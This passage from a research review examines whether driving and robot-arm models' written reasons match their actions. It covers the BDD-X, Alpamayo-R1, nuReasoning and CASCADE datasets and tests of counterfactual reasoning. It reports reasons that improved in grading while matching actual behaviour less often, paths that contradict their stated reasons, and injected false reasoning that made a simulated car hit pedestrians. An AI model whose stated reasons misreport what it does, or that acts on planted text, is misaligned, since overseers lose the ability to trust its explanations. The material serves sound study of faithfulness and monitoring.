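Putting computed facts about the agent into the prompt is not enough either. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) worked from the policy itself instead of a tree that imitates it. They calculated how much each number in the agent's input had contributed to its choice and gave these contributions to several language models. With an ordinary prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models often made reasoning errors. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision raised the larger models' scores by an average of 23% for logical soundness and 17% for agreement with the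 contributions. Smaller models gained more from further training on example explanations, with increases of 58% and 52% on the same measures.

Changing only the evidence about the agent is a more direct test than hiding a game's name, which changes what a model can remember. The ambiguous states in search and rescue provide this test. A searcher and a rescuer make the same move in the same state, so GPT-4 can tell which one it is describing only from the decision path. It named the right strategy in 90% of cases for both, so its account of the strategy must have come from the path. The same test could detect a model that explains from memory, because its explanation would stay the same when the path changed.

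## Driving: from free human explanations to fixed decisions with open causes

The search-and-rescue researchers scripted their agents, so they knew the correct reason for each action. No one has that knowledge for a neural network that drives a car, so researchers have collected reasons from people who drive or watch recordings of driving, and more recently from language models that process the same recordings. In the early datasets, people wrote explanations in their own words. Newer datasets take the action from a fixed list and leave only the cause open-ended.

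### Reasons from onlookers

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built the BDD-X dataset from dashcam videos of people driving. They hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who knew US traffic rules and asked them to imagine being driving instructors. Whenever the driver did something new, the worker marked when the action started and ended, then described the action in one box, such as "The car is moving into the left lane", and gave the reason in another, such as "because the school bus in front of it is stopping." The dataset covers 77 hours of driving in 6,984 videos, with more than 26,000 actions.

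Two workers annotated the same video in 998 cases. To measure how far onlookers agree, Kim and colleagues compared the two workers' reasons using CIDEr, a score that counts shared runs of words, as BLEU does, but gives more weight to rare ones. In 165 stretches of video, both workers had described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 201. A reason taken from a different video with the same description scored 137, about two thirds as much. Much of the agreement therefore came from knowing the action alone, since "because the light is red" is a good guess for almost any stop, even without seeing the video.

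### Tying the explanation to the controller's attention

Kim and colleagues wanted their explainer to do more than predict what an onlooker would write. They first trained a controller, a neural network that outputs an acceleration and a change of course from camera images. The controller divides its view into a grid of 240 regions and gives each region i an attention weight α_i. The weights add up to 1, and its later layers receive only the weighted sum of the regions, so a region with a weight of zero cannot affect the driving.

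They then froze the controller and trained a second network to produce the sentences. It had three versions:

- With strong alignment, the explainer receives the regions as the controller has weighted them.
- With weak alignment, the explainer computes its own weights β_i, and training penalises it for differing from the controller.
- With no alignment, the explainer computes its own weights without a penalty. Kim and colleagues call its output rationalization.

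All three also received the controller's acceleration and change of course. The penalty for weak alignment is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

Σ α_i log(α_i / β_i)

Suppose the view had only three regions, and the controller gave 0.7 of its attention to a traffic light, 0.2 to a car and 0.1 to a shop. If the explainer used the same weights, the divergence would be 0. If it gave 0.1 to the light, 0.2 to the car and 0.7 to the shop, the divergence would be 1.17, and training would push the explainer's attention towards the light.

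In one example, the controller attended to the car in front. The aligned explainer gave the reason "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the unaligned explainer gave "because it's turning to the right". The reasons from every aligned version also had higher BLEU scores than those from the unaligned one, though all the scores were low, between 6.5 and 7.3 out of 100.

Human judges found little difference between the three versions' explanations. Three people rated each explanation for 250 stretches of video, and Kim and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if at least two judges accepted it. By this measure, 66.0% of explanations were correct with weak alignment, 64.0% with none and 62.4% with strong alignment. Weak alignment beat no alignment by five explanations out of 250, which is too few to show that alignment helped. All three versions were much better at describing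 the action than explaining it, with more than 90% of descriptions correct.

These ratings measure accuracy, because the judges compared each sentence with the video and not with the controller. The study did not directly test faithfulness, which alignment was meant to improve. Kim and colleagues note that a region can receive attention without affecting the output. They mention an earlier method that could filter out such regions but leave it for future work. They also acknowledge that their training sentences are rationalizations by observers, so even if alignment directs the explainer to the same part of the image as the controller, the explainer still learns from observers what to write about it.

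### Reasons spoken at the wheel

A driver can give reasons that an onlooker cannot see. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded a driving instructor who thought aloud, a technique he had practised before, while he drove a car full of sensors around London. They analysed three one-hour videos, which included 87 stops and 60 lane changes.

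The instructor usually said what he had noticed, then what he planned to do, and made general remarks once the car was moving steadily again. He mostly gave the plan before the manoeuvre, but sometimes during or after it. The BDD-X workers, by contrast, could wind the video forwards and backwards before explaining it.

Some of the driver's reasons were about things that had not happened. He said he did not go through one gap because his vehicle was quite big, and that "if I were on a little sports car, I might do it." He also described where he would have been stuck if he had tried to pass a bus. An onlooker would see only that the car waited, and would probably mention the bus but not the option the driver had rejected. But this evidence comes from one expert, and nobody asked onlookers to explain the same drives.

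Omeiza and colleagues used the instructor's commentary to decide what an explanation should contain and in what order, then built a template system instead of training a network on his words. For each video frame, they recorded the traffic light, the most influential road user in each of three lanes, and the car's next action. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) learned to predict the current action from these facts and was right for 75% of the test frames. A program then chose the most important tests on a tree's path and put them into words, as in "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops", where "ego" means the car itself.

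Twenty licensed drivers rated the program's explanations for 12 short clips. On average, 14 of the 20 rated an explanation of a stop as fully correct, but only 2.3 did so for a change to the right lane. Lane changes were rarer in the data, and their causes were often missing from the table. In one clip, the car's lane ran into roadside buildings, but the table had no column for buildings. The program explained the car's move to the left by its next goal, moving to the right.

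That next goal was also future information, because the researchers took it from what the driver did some frames later. An autonomous car's planner could supply its next goal in advance, but the goal would be unavailable to a system that has only the camera images up to that moment.

### Three faults in free-form labels

A reason that depends on the future is one of three faults that NVIDIA researchers found in existing driving labels. Their paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), presents a vision-language-action model of the same name, which produces a short reasoning trace and then a path for the next six seconds. To train it, the team needed explanations that fitted what the car actually did. They criticised free-form labels on three grounds:

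- **Vague behaviour.** A label for a scene with a person pushing a trolley towards the car ends with "Please be cautious." That could mean slowing down, steering away or doing nothing.
- **Superficial causes.** A label for a motorway scene mentions that it is sunny, which has no bearing on how the car moves.
- **Causes that lie in the future.** Annotators often watch the whole video before they write. They might explain why a car slows down by mentioning a pedestrian who steps into the road three seconds later.

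The last fault does the most damage in training. If the pedestrian is in the label but not yet in the images, training rewards the model for mentioning someone it has no evidence for. Hiding random cells of the game board created a similar problem in the Frogger research.

Earlier work had already moved away from free sentences. According to *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of the field, the BDD-OIA dataset pairs complicated scenes from BDD-X with new explanations that focus on the objects influencing the decision. The NVIDIA team went further by fixing the list of decisions and the moment at which a cause must be visible.

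### A closed list of decisions and an open list of causes

The NVIDIA scheme allows seven longitudinal decisions, which concern speed, and eight lateral ones, which concern steering. Longitudinal decisions include following the vehicle ahead, yielding to someone with priority and stopping at a red light. Lateral decisions include changing lane, turning and nudging sideways within the lane to avoid an obstacle. An annotator chooses at most one of each, or "None".

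The guidelines suggest seven categories of causes, such as other road users, traffic lights, road layout, the planned route and the weather, but annotators can add anything else that directly influenced the decision.

Each label belongs to a keyframe, the moment just before the car responds to something, usually half a second before the manoeuvre begins. For a traffic light, the keyframe is the later of that moment and the frame in which the light turns yellow or red. Otherwise, if a driver braked 0.3 seconds after the light turned yellow, the keyframe would show a green light. When a driver prepares for a manoeuvre over several seconds, such as by waiting for a gap before changing lane, the annotators mark a range of frames instead.

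Human annotators then work in two stages:

1. They watch the two seconds before the keyframe and list everything that might influence the driver.
2. They watch the following six seconds and discard the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, they choose the first decision after the keyframe and write a sentence that links it to causes from the first stage. They may also mention the route or a traffic rule.

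A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors recheck 10% to 20% of them. Annotators must link every decision to a cause from the first stage, or mark the cause as unobserved and explain why. The cause must logically explain the decision. Annotators should prefer the immediate cause to background conditions and choose "None" if the driver's decision has not changed.

In an invented scene, a car follows a van towards a junction and starts to brake 10 seconds into the clip. Under the rules, the keyframe is at 9.5 seconds and the first stage covers 7.5 to 9.5 seconds.

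| What happens | When | In the label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van brakes | 9.0 s | Yes | It is visible before the keyframe and makes the car slow down |
| The light beyond the van is red | From 8.0 s | No | The van is the more immediate cause |
| The sun is shining | Throughout | No | It does not affect the decision |
| A pedestrian steps off the kerb | 12.0 s | No | It happens after the keyframe |

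The longitudinal decision is to follow the vehicle ahead, and the lateral decision is "None" because the car stays in its lane. The label could read "The car slows to keep a safe gap because the van ahead is braking." A careless free-form label for the same clip, such as "It is a sunny day, and the driver should watch out for the pedestrian", has all three faults.

The scheme combines a template with free text. A program can check the decision, because it comes from a short list in which each item corresponds to a kind of movement. The open list of causes avoids the main weakness of Hayes and Shah's predicates, which could not describe a highway car that moved aside for an ambulance. An annotator who saw the ambulance could write it down. The trained model may still be unable to learn from that label, because in the experiments it received images from only two forward-facing cameras, which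 would not show an ambulance coming from behind.

The rule about immediate causes makes labels consistent, but it can replace a driver's real reason with a nearer cause. In the invented scene, a driver who looks past the van may slow because of the red light, and would have slowed even if the van had kept going. The London instructor drove this way, at one point noticing "lots of bright lights so there's gonna be traffic coming up there." Under the NVIDIA rules, an annotator would probably name the first slowing vehicle in front of him as the cause.

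### Who wrote the labels

The full dataset has 700,000 labelled video segments, too many for people to label them all. The team planned for people to label or verify about 10% and used automatic labels for the rest. A program finds the keyframes by detecting changes in the car's movement, such as the start of gentle braking. GPT-5 then receives the video and the car's recorded path and speed, with instructions to look for causes in the two seconds before the keyframe and identify the decision from the six seconds after it.

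The paper includes one direct comparison of structured and free-form labels, on an evaluation set of 2,000 samples. GPT-5 graded the labels by answering true-or-false questions about the decision and about whether the causes were present and explained it. Structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones, and GPT-5's grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time.

The gain is large but hard to interpret, because the paper gives neither score. If the maximum was 100%, the free-form labels must have scored below 43%, since a higher score could not have risen by 132.8%. The questions also asked for what the structured format requires, an explicit decision with its causes, so free-form labels were bound to do worse. GPT-5 was also grading labels of a kind it had produced itself. The comparison shows that the structured labels followed the rules much better, but not that a model learns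 to drive better from them than from free-form labels.

### Does the model drive better with reasons?

The team trained three versions of the model on the same clips. The first produced only a path. Before producing a path, the second listed small movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and the third wrote a full reasoning trace with a decision and its causes. For each test clip, each version generated six possible paths. Its score was the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest of the six, so a lower score is better.

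| Model and test | Path only | Movements, then path | Decision and causes, then path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route given | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| 3 billion parameters, no route given | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Same model, difficult scenes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The model with full traces did best in every row. In difficult scenes its error was 0.126 metres (about 12%) smaller than the path-only model's. Listing movements without causes accounted for just over half of that gain (0.066 metres), and for almost three quarters of the gain in the larger model. In the first row, however, listing movements made the paths worse. Some of the benefit seems to come from committing to a manoeuvre before drawing the path, and the causes add more.

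No version learned from free-form explanations, so there is no evidence that the structured format caused any of this improvement. A model trained on the same number of free-form explanations might have done just as well, or it might have done worse than the path-only model.

The team also had the models drive in a simulator built from recordings of 75 difficult scenes. The model with full traces left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the path-only model. It came too close to another road user in 3% of scenes, compared with 4%, a difference of about one scene. The paper reports uncertainties of two to three percentage points for these rates, so the improvement in staying on the road is more convincing than the improvement in keeping a distance from others.

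Generating the reasons also takes time. On the team's test hardware, the model took 99 milliseconds for each decision, including 70 for the reasoning trace. The usual limit for real-time driving is 100 milliseconds.

### What reinforcement learning added

A model trained on good labels can still produce a good reason and a path that contradicts it. In one example, the reasoning trace had the car stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the path stopped halfway and never continued. The team therefore continued training with reinforcement learning and three kinds of reward:

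- Another large model compares the reasoning trace with the label from the dataset and gives it a grade from 0 to 5.
- A program turns the generated path into a list of movements and compares them with the behaviour described in the trace. The reward is 1 if they agree in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
- A third reward favours safe paths.

The team added the rewards one at a time to a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The distances below are for the model's most likely path, not the best of six, so they are larger than those in the previous table.

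| Training | Grade for reasons | Reasons match path | Distance from recorded path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reward for consistency added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With reward for safety added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows that when the team rewarded only the reasons, the reasons received much better grades but matched the car's path less often. Someone who judged the explanations only by reading them would have seen a clear improvement, even though they had become a worse guide to what the car was about to do.

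The model's best-known gains, a 45% improvement in the grade for reasons and a 37% improvement in consistency, both come from reinforcement learning. After training on the structured labels alone, reasons and paths still disagreed in 38% of cases. However, the fixed list of decisions made the consistency reward possible, because the program has to recognise a decision in the reasoning trace before it can compare it with the path. It gives no reward when it can't find one, so a trace that said only "Please be cautious" would always get 0.

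The score of 0.85 measures whether the path matches the model's stated action, not whether the stated reason is faithful. The declaration score for Thought Cloning has the same limit. If the model produced "slow down because a pedestrian is crossing" and the path slowed down, the program would give the full reward even if there was no pedestrian. The grade for reasons might catch that mistake, but it measures agreement with labels, most of which GPT-5 wrote. Other researchers have since tested more directly whether Alpamayo's reasons match its manoeuvres.

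### Labels fitted to what the car did

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar scheme for 20,000 clips of unusual driving situations, such as roadworks or a pedestrian in a risky position. A clip with an unusual object qualified only if the object changed how the car behaved. Each label combines one of nine longitudinal actions and one of seven lateral actions with a one-sentence explanation of the cause.

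Most of the fixed actions describe only movement, such as "Slow down gently" or "Left lane change". Some of NVIDIA's decisions also contain part of the reason, as "yield" implies that someone else has priority. A program can check a gentle slowdown from the car's speed alone, but to check that the car yielded, it would need to know about the other road user.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the labels. One expert reviewed each draft, and another checked the result. The experts agreed with 84.69% of the decision labels as drafted. They corrected the errors and removed cases that remained unclear.

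Gemini's instructions required it to interpret the scene in a way that justified the car's recorded future path, even if the camera images or traffic signals seemed inconsistent with that path. If a distracted driver brakes for no good reason, the instructions lead Gemini to look for something in the scene that called for braking, and there will often be a parked car or a distant pedestrian it can cite. The reviewers can reject a cause that isn't in the images, but they can't easily reject a visible car or pedestrian that plausibly explains the braking.

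Huang and colleagues warn that the labels reflect what the car did, "not a uniquely valid decision or the driver's internal reasoning." They add that access to the future path can bias an explanation, even though the instructions limit causes to those found in past and present images. A model that scores well has therefore learned to match a checked explanation of someone's behaviour, but it may not have identified the cause.

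The warning applies to NVIDIA's labels too, because a keyframe rules out causes that had not yet appeared but can't identify the real cause among those that had. If one driver slows because the van ahead is braking and another because they are looking for a parking space behind it, the recordings could be identical, and both recordings would get the label about the van.

Like the London instructor's comments, some of the nuReasoning labels also cover actions the driver did not take, rating each as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. The experts agreed with 76.11% of Gemini's drafts of these ratings, a lower share than for the decisions. Nobody carried out the alternative actions, so the ratings are judgements about what would have happened.

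### Learning from reasons without producing them

The nuReasoning team also ran a test that the Alpamayo-R1 comparisons lack. They trained versions of a driving model that differed only in whether they also learned to produce the labels, then switched off the text when the model drove. The planning score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded path:

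| Training | Text while driving | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | No | 64.98 |
| Paths and decision labels | No | 70.91 |
| Paths and decision labels | Yes | 70.23 |
| Paths and labels for decisions, alternatives and the positions of objects | No | 73.09 |

Training the model to produce decision labels raised its score by about 6 points, although it produced no reasons when it was tested. A separately trained version that generated a reason before its path scored slightly lower and took 1,712 milliseconds per decision instead of 202.

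Lampinen and colleagues' odd-one-out agent also benefited from explanations that it had to predict only during training, and the Alpamayo-R1 model may have benefited in the same way. Its team compared models trained with and without reasons, but did not test a model that had learned from reasons and then drove without them. It is therefore unclear from the results whether the reasoning trace helps when the model makes a decision or only during training.

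### Causes as links that a program can check

Another NVIDIA team put more work into annotating the causes. For *CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026), people annotated and reviewed 2,066 clips without help from a language model. Each 20-second clip took between half an hour and two hours. The whole project took about 1,500 hours, plus 300 hours to train the annotators.

The annotators recorded the actions of the car and of everyone relevant to it, with start and end times, and drew links between them rather than writing a sentence. A "because-of" link connects an action to its direct cause. An "influenced-by" link connects a road user to something, such as a green light or a row of cones, that affects their decisions without necessarily causing a particular action. The dataset has 3,749 "because-of" links and 2,979 "influenced-by" entries.

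One action can be the cause of another, so the links can form chains. In the invented scene with the van, an annotator would link the car's braking to the van's braking, and the van's braking to the red light. The annotator can therefore record both the immediate cause and the one behind it, whereas NVIDIA's earlier rules required choosing between them. Chains of two or more links occur in 28% of the clips, and the longest have five.

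A program can compare a model's answer with these links one at a time, so no second language model has to grade it. If a model linked the car's braking to the van and to a pedestrian, the program would count one correct link (to the van), one false link (to the pedestrian) and one missing link (from the van to the red light). Schmalfuss and colleagues present the dataset as a way to check both driving models and automatic labels, but they do not yet report scores for any model.

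Annotators could also mark a cause as unknown, which they did 335 times. Of these cases, 98 concerned the car with the camera and 237 concerned other road users, even though the dataset has far fewer causal links for other road users. This makes sense because the camera shows roughly what the car's driver could see, but not what was in front of everyone else. In other datasets, an annotator or a language model might have filled these gaps with plausible guesses, which nobody could later have distinguished from the other recorded causes.

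The links are still people's judgements about recorded events. Schmalfuss and colleagues acknowledge that nobody intervened in the scenes to verify the causes. Researchers cannot run such a test on a recorded drive, but they can run it on a driving model in a simulator.

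## Do a driving model's stated reasons match its manoeuvres?

If a driving model writes a reason before it steers, researchers can test that reason by comparing it with the path the model produces, or by changing it and seeing whether the path changes too. The comparison works on thousands of scenes at once, but only changing the reason can show whether it influenced the path.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, relied mainly on comparison. They distinguished functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning could be functional without being faithful if, for example, writing any text gave the network more computation before it chose a path.

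The researchers began by comparing two versions of Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, one saved before reinforcement learning and one after. For 200 scenes, an annotator read both versions' traces next to the camera image and judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the recorded one.

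After reinforcement learning, the car's sideways position improved most reliably where the reasoning trace had also improved. However, paths also often improved where the trace had stayed much the same, even if it did not fit the scene, and where the annotator preferred the older trace. A better path is therefore poor evidence of a better reason. But the comparison does not prove that the path is independent of the trace. The model might write "slow down for the red light" both before and after training, and the trained version might be better at turning that sentence into smooth braking.

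### Five checks on one trace

For a closer look, Foutter and colleagues trained their own driving model to produce its output in fixed stages. From an observation o, such as the camera image and the car's speed, it generates a description of the scene z₁, a justification z₂, a decision z₃ and a path a. The path consists of 24 points, a quarter of a second apart. The decision comes from a closed vocabulary based on Alpamayo-R1's, with seven options for speed and eleven for steering. If every stage depended only on the one before it, the probability of the whole output would be:

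P(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = P(z₁ | o) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₂) × P(a | z₃)

The team checks four neighbouring pairs in this chain and one pair that skips a stage, the justification and the path. R(u, v) is 1 if v is consistent with u and 0 if it is not. The score for the whole trace is the product:

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

A single failure makes F zero. In an invented example, a cyclist rides out of a side street in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The model outputs the description "a residential street with a cyclist entering from the right" and the justification "The cyclist is crossing our lane, so the car must stop." Its decision is "yield" and "lane keeping". Its path keeps the car in the lane and slows it to 25 km/h.

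| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 1 | The street and the cyclist are in the image |
| Scene description and justification | 1 | A cyclist in the lane is a reason to stop |
| Justification and decision | 1 | Stopping for a cyclist is a way of yielding |
| Decision and path | 1 | A car can yield by slowing down |
| Justification and path | 0 | The justification requires a stop, and the car never stops |

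The label "yield" covers both slowing and stopping, so the path satisfies the label even though it contradicts the sentence the label stands for. Without the fifth check, this trace would get a perfect score.

The second check differs between the formula and the experiments. In the experiments, the automatic judge is instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description. A justification that cites a visible van would pass even if the description omitted the van, so the scores do not show whether the justification follows from the description.

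### Why a perfect score does not establish faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues call a model faithful if overwriting part of its trace makes the later stages change to match. If an experimenter changes the decision from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the path must turn right, with no separate influence from the camera image that could restore the original path. Each stage therefore comes entirely from the one before, so a perfect judge would find every pair consistent and F would always be 1. Under this definition, full consistency is necessary for faithfulness.

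A match between the trace and the path is not sufficient to show that the model used the trace, because it can compute the path without it. The model could have learned the text and the action separately, as with the Thought Cloning agent and its red door, and still pass all five checks. This could happen in Foutter and colleagues' model, since the part that generates the path receives the image as well as the trace. They acknowledge that a consistent trace may still be a rationalization.

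The argument for necessity also assumes that each stage follows sensibly from the last. A car could give a faithful but inaccurate reason for stopping, like the delivery robot that mistook a shadow for a cyclist, and its trace would fail the first check. A model can therefore lose points for poor perception as well as for invented reasons.

### Pinocchio, a critic that rewards consistency

People cannot check every trace during training, so Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, a model that scores another model's output, called Pinocchio. They started from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on 40,000 driving records. A quarter of the records were annotations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another quarter were the driving model's own output. The team introduced errors into the remaining half by swapping in a field from another record or having Gemini rewrite a field.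 Gemini then labelled each of the five pairs in every record as consistent or inconsistent.

To check Gemini's labels, four people labelled 100 of the records. Excluding ties, Gemini's labels matched the majority's in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The four often disagreed about whether a description fitted an image. Their average agreement on that check was 0.475 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 94%, and it did worst on the two checks that involve the scene.

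During reinforcement learning, Pinocchio estimates the probability P_e that each pair e is consistent. The reward is:

−(average distance from the recorded path) + Σ log P_e + (a reward for correct format)

If Pinocchio gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the middle term is −0.53. If one pair drops to 0.05, the term falls to −3.42. One clear contradiction therefore penalises the model about as much as 2.9 metres of extra error in its path.

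The team trained on drives in the United States, tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, and used Gemini to judge consistency. In the table, "reference judge" means a reward from a general-purpose model that compared the output with a reference answer, much as in Alpamayo-R1's training.

| German test set | Before reinforcement learning | Path reward only | Reference judge | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
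| All five checks passed | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Image and scene description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Image and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and decision | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Decision and path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Average error of the path | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

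Compared with the path reward alone, Pinocchio raised full consistency by 18 percentage points but made the path about 0.15 metres (4%) less accurate. Its lead over the reference judge was much smaller, at 3.9 points in Germany and 2.4 on a separate American test set. Gemini both supplied Pinocchio's training labels and graded the test, so part of that lead may come from Pinocchio more closely matching how Gemini grades.

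Before reinforcement learning, the justification already agreed with the decision more than 95% of the time, but the path matched the justification in only 43.2% of cases. Most of the contradictions were between the text and the car's movement, so someone who read only the text would have found it coherent.

The team also tried a reward meant more directly to make the path depend on the trace. The model received this reward when its path was more probable after its own reasoning than after reasoning for a different manoeuvre. Full consistency was 43.9%, almost the same as with the path reward alone. The model may have come to depend more on its trace, but a consistency score cannot detect that.

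A mismatch between a model's stated reason and its path can be a useful warning, even without proof that the reasons are faithful. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) hand-labelled 150 pairs of traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. They rejected 50 traces, mostly for citing something the images did not support. In 26 of the other 100 pairs, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving. A monitor that looked only for mismatches would also have missed the two unsafe paths that matched their stated reasons.

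### Hazards painted into 66 scenes

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini paint a hazard into each, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Every model drove the original and the altered scene. Gemini then judged whether the reasoning identified the hazard, whether the path reacted to it, and whether the two fitted each other and the hazard. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

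| Model | Reasoning | Path | Both fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Trained with path reward only | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Trained with reference judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

Alpamayo's percentages fit a total of 65 scenes better than 66, perhaps because Gemini could not score one of them. The paper describes the result as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, but the difference is two scenes. If the two models were equally good, the Pinocchio model would lead by at least this much about a third of the time by chance. The test therefore provides almost no evidence that training for consistency helps with rare hazards, though it is better evidence that all four models did badly.

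The counts for the Pinocchio model also show a kind of unfaithfulness that can't be seen in the total. Its path reacted properly in 21 scenes, but its reasoning clearly identified the hazard in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the car responded to something that its stated reason did not properly describe.

### Changing the reason and watching the car

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the models' reasoning in a driving simulator and kept every other input the same. As a control, they fed each model its own text through the same procedure, and this changed nothing.

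Their results for a model called ORION show that agreement can be misleading, because ORION's text influenced its driving but not through the text's meaning. When a pedestrian was crossing nearby, ORION's text and actions agreed 92% of the time, compared with 47% for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. It shortened ORION's planned path at 81.9% of steps, and the same words in random order shortened it at 81.4%. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path at 90.4% of steps and had nearly twice the effect.

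Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of a stated reason. On an empty street, a false reason about a pedestrian left the car 14.9 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds, and a false reason about a stopped car left it 20.1 metres behind. The effects on the planned path were three to five times weaker for the public version of Alpamayo-R1, which was trained without reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but note that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and learned from more data.

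If a model's stated reasons influence its driving, a false reason can make the car hit someone. When left to its own reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for every obstacle the researchers placed in the simulated road. When they inserted text telling it that the road was clear and it should accelerate, it crashed in all four trials with a pedestrian near the kerb and in three of four with a pedestrian in the middle of the lane. It still stopped every time for a stopped car in the lane. The simulator's images were unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on text than it would on a real road.

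Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, reached a less favourable conclusion, judging the link between reasoning and driving to be weak in four models, including ORION and both versions of Alpamayo. They changed the decision in each trace, for example from nudging left to nudging right, and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase, to separate the effect of meaning from that of wording. The remaining effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras. They also reran the models after erasing from the images objects that the traces had named.

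The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Blanking the cameras removes almost everything a driver needs, so an effect can be much smaller than that and still matter at a junction. The model can also plan its path from information unrelated to the trace. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found that training driving models without reasoning barely changed their planning scores, but removing the car's motion and route from the input lowered the scores sharply.

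In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether better reasons would make Alpamayo 1.5 drive better. In one scene, the model planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted a reason that cited the arrow, the car slowed to a stop, and the error of its best path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

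A separate model, trained to detect when a trace was going wrong, then guided it towards better wording without changing Alpamayo itself. The share of correct traces, as judged by another AI model, rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In the 300 simulated drives where Alpamayo had strayed farthest from the recorded route, collisions fell from 46 to 32. Only the text had changed, so it must have affected the driving. Across all 888 drives, however, the collision rate fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not a significant difference.

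### The same test on a robot arm

Robot arms are easier to test, because an experimenter can give the robot one goal in its instruction and another in its reasoning. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a new trace before every ten movements of a simulated arm. They swapped the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts at ten tasks:

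| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Taken from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the robot was given the wrong instruction, inserting the correct reasoning raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. All ten tasks took place in the same scene, so the robot could not have worked out the goal from the image, and the inserted reasoning must have guided its movements. But the reasoning did not fully override the instruction. Success was still 38 points below normal, while the team had predicted a gap of 5 to 15.

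Karnik and colleagues got almost the opposite result from the same model. Over 100 attempts, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with the model's own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. Reversing the action in the reasoning, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences was significant. When the reasoning included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved as described in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and did not noticeably move in the rest. Some of those intentions may have been for later, since an arm has to reach an object before it can grasp it, but that does not explain why the gripper sometimes closed after the reasoning included an intention to open it.

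The difference probably comes from what other information the robot had. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the model could still get its goal from there when the trace was wrong. Trinh and colleagues removed that alternative in their main test. In three other sets of tasks, swapping objects only in the trace lowered performance much less, by 3 to 6 points, because the scene or the instruction left less for the trace to determine. Karnik and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size with 100 attempts.

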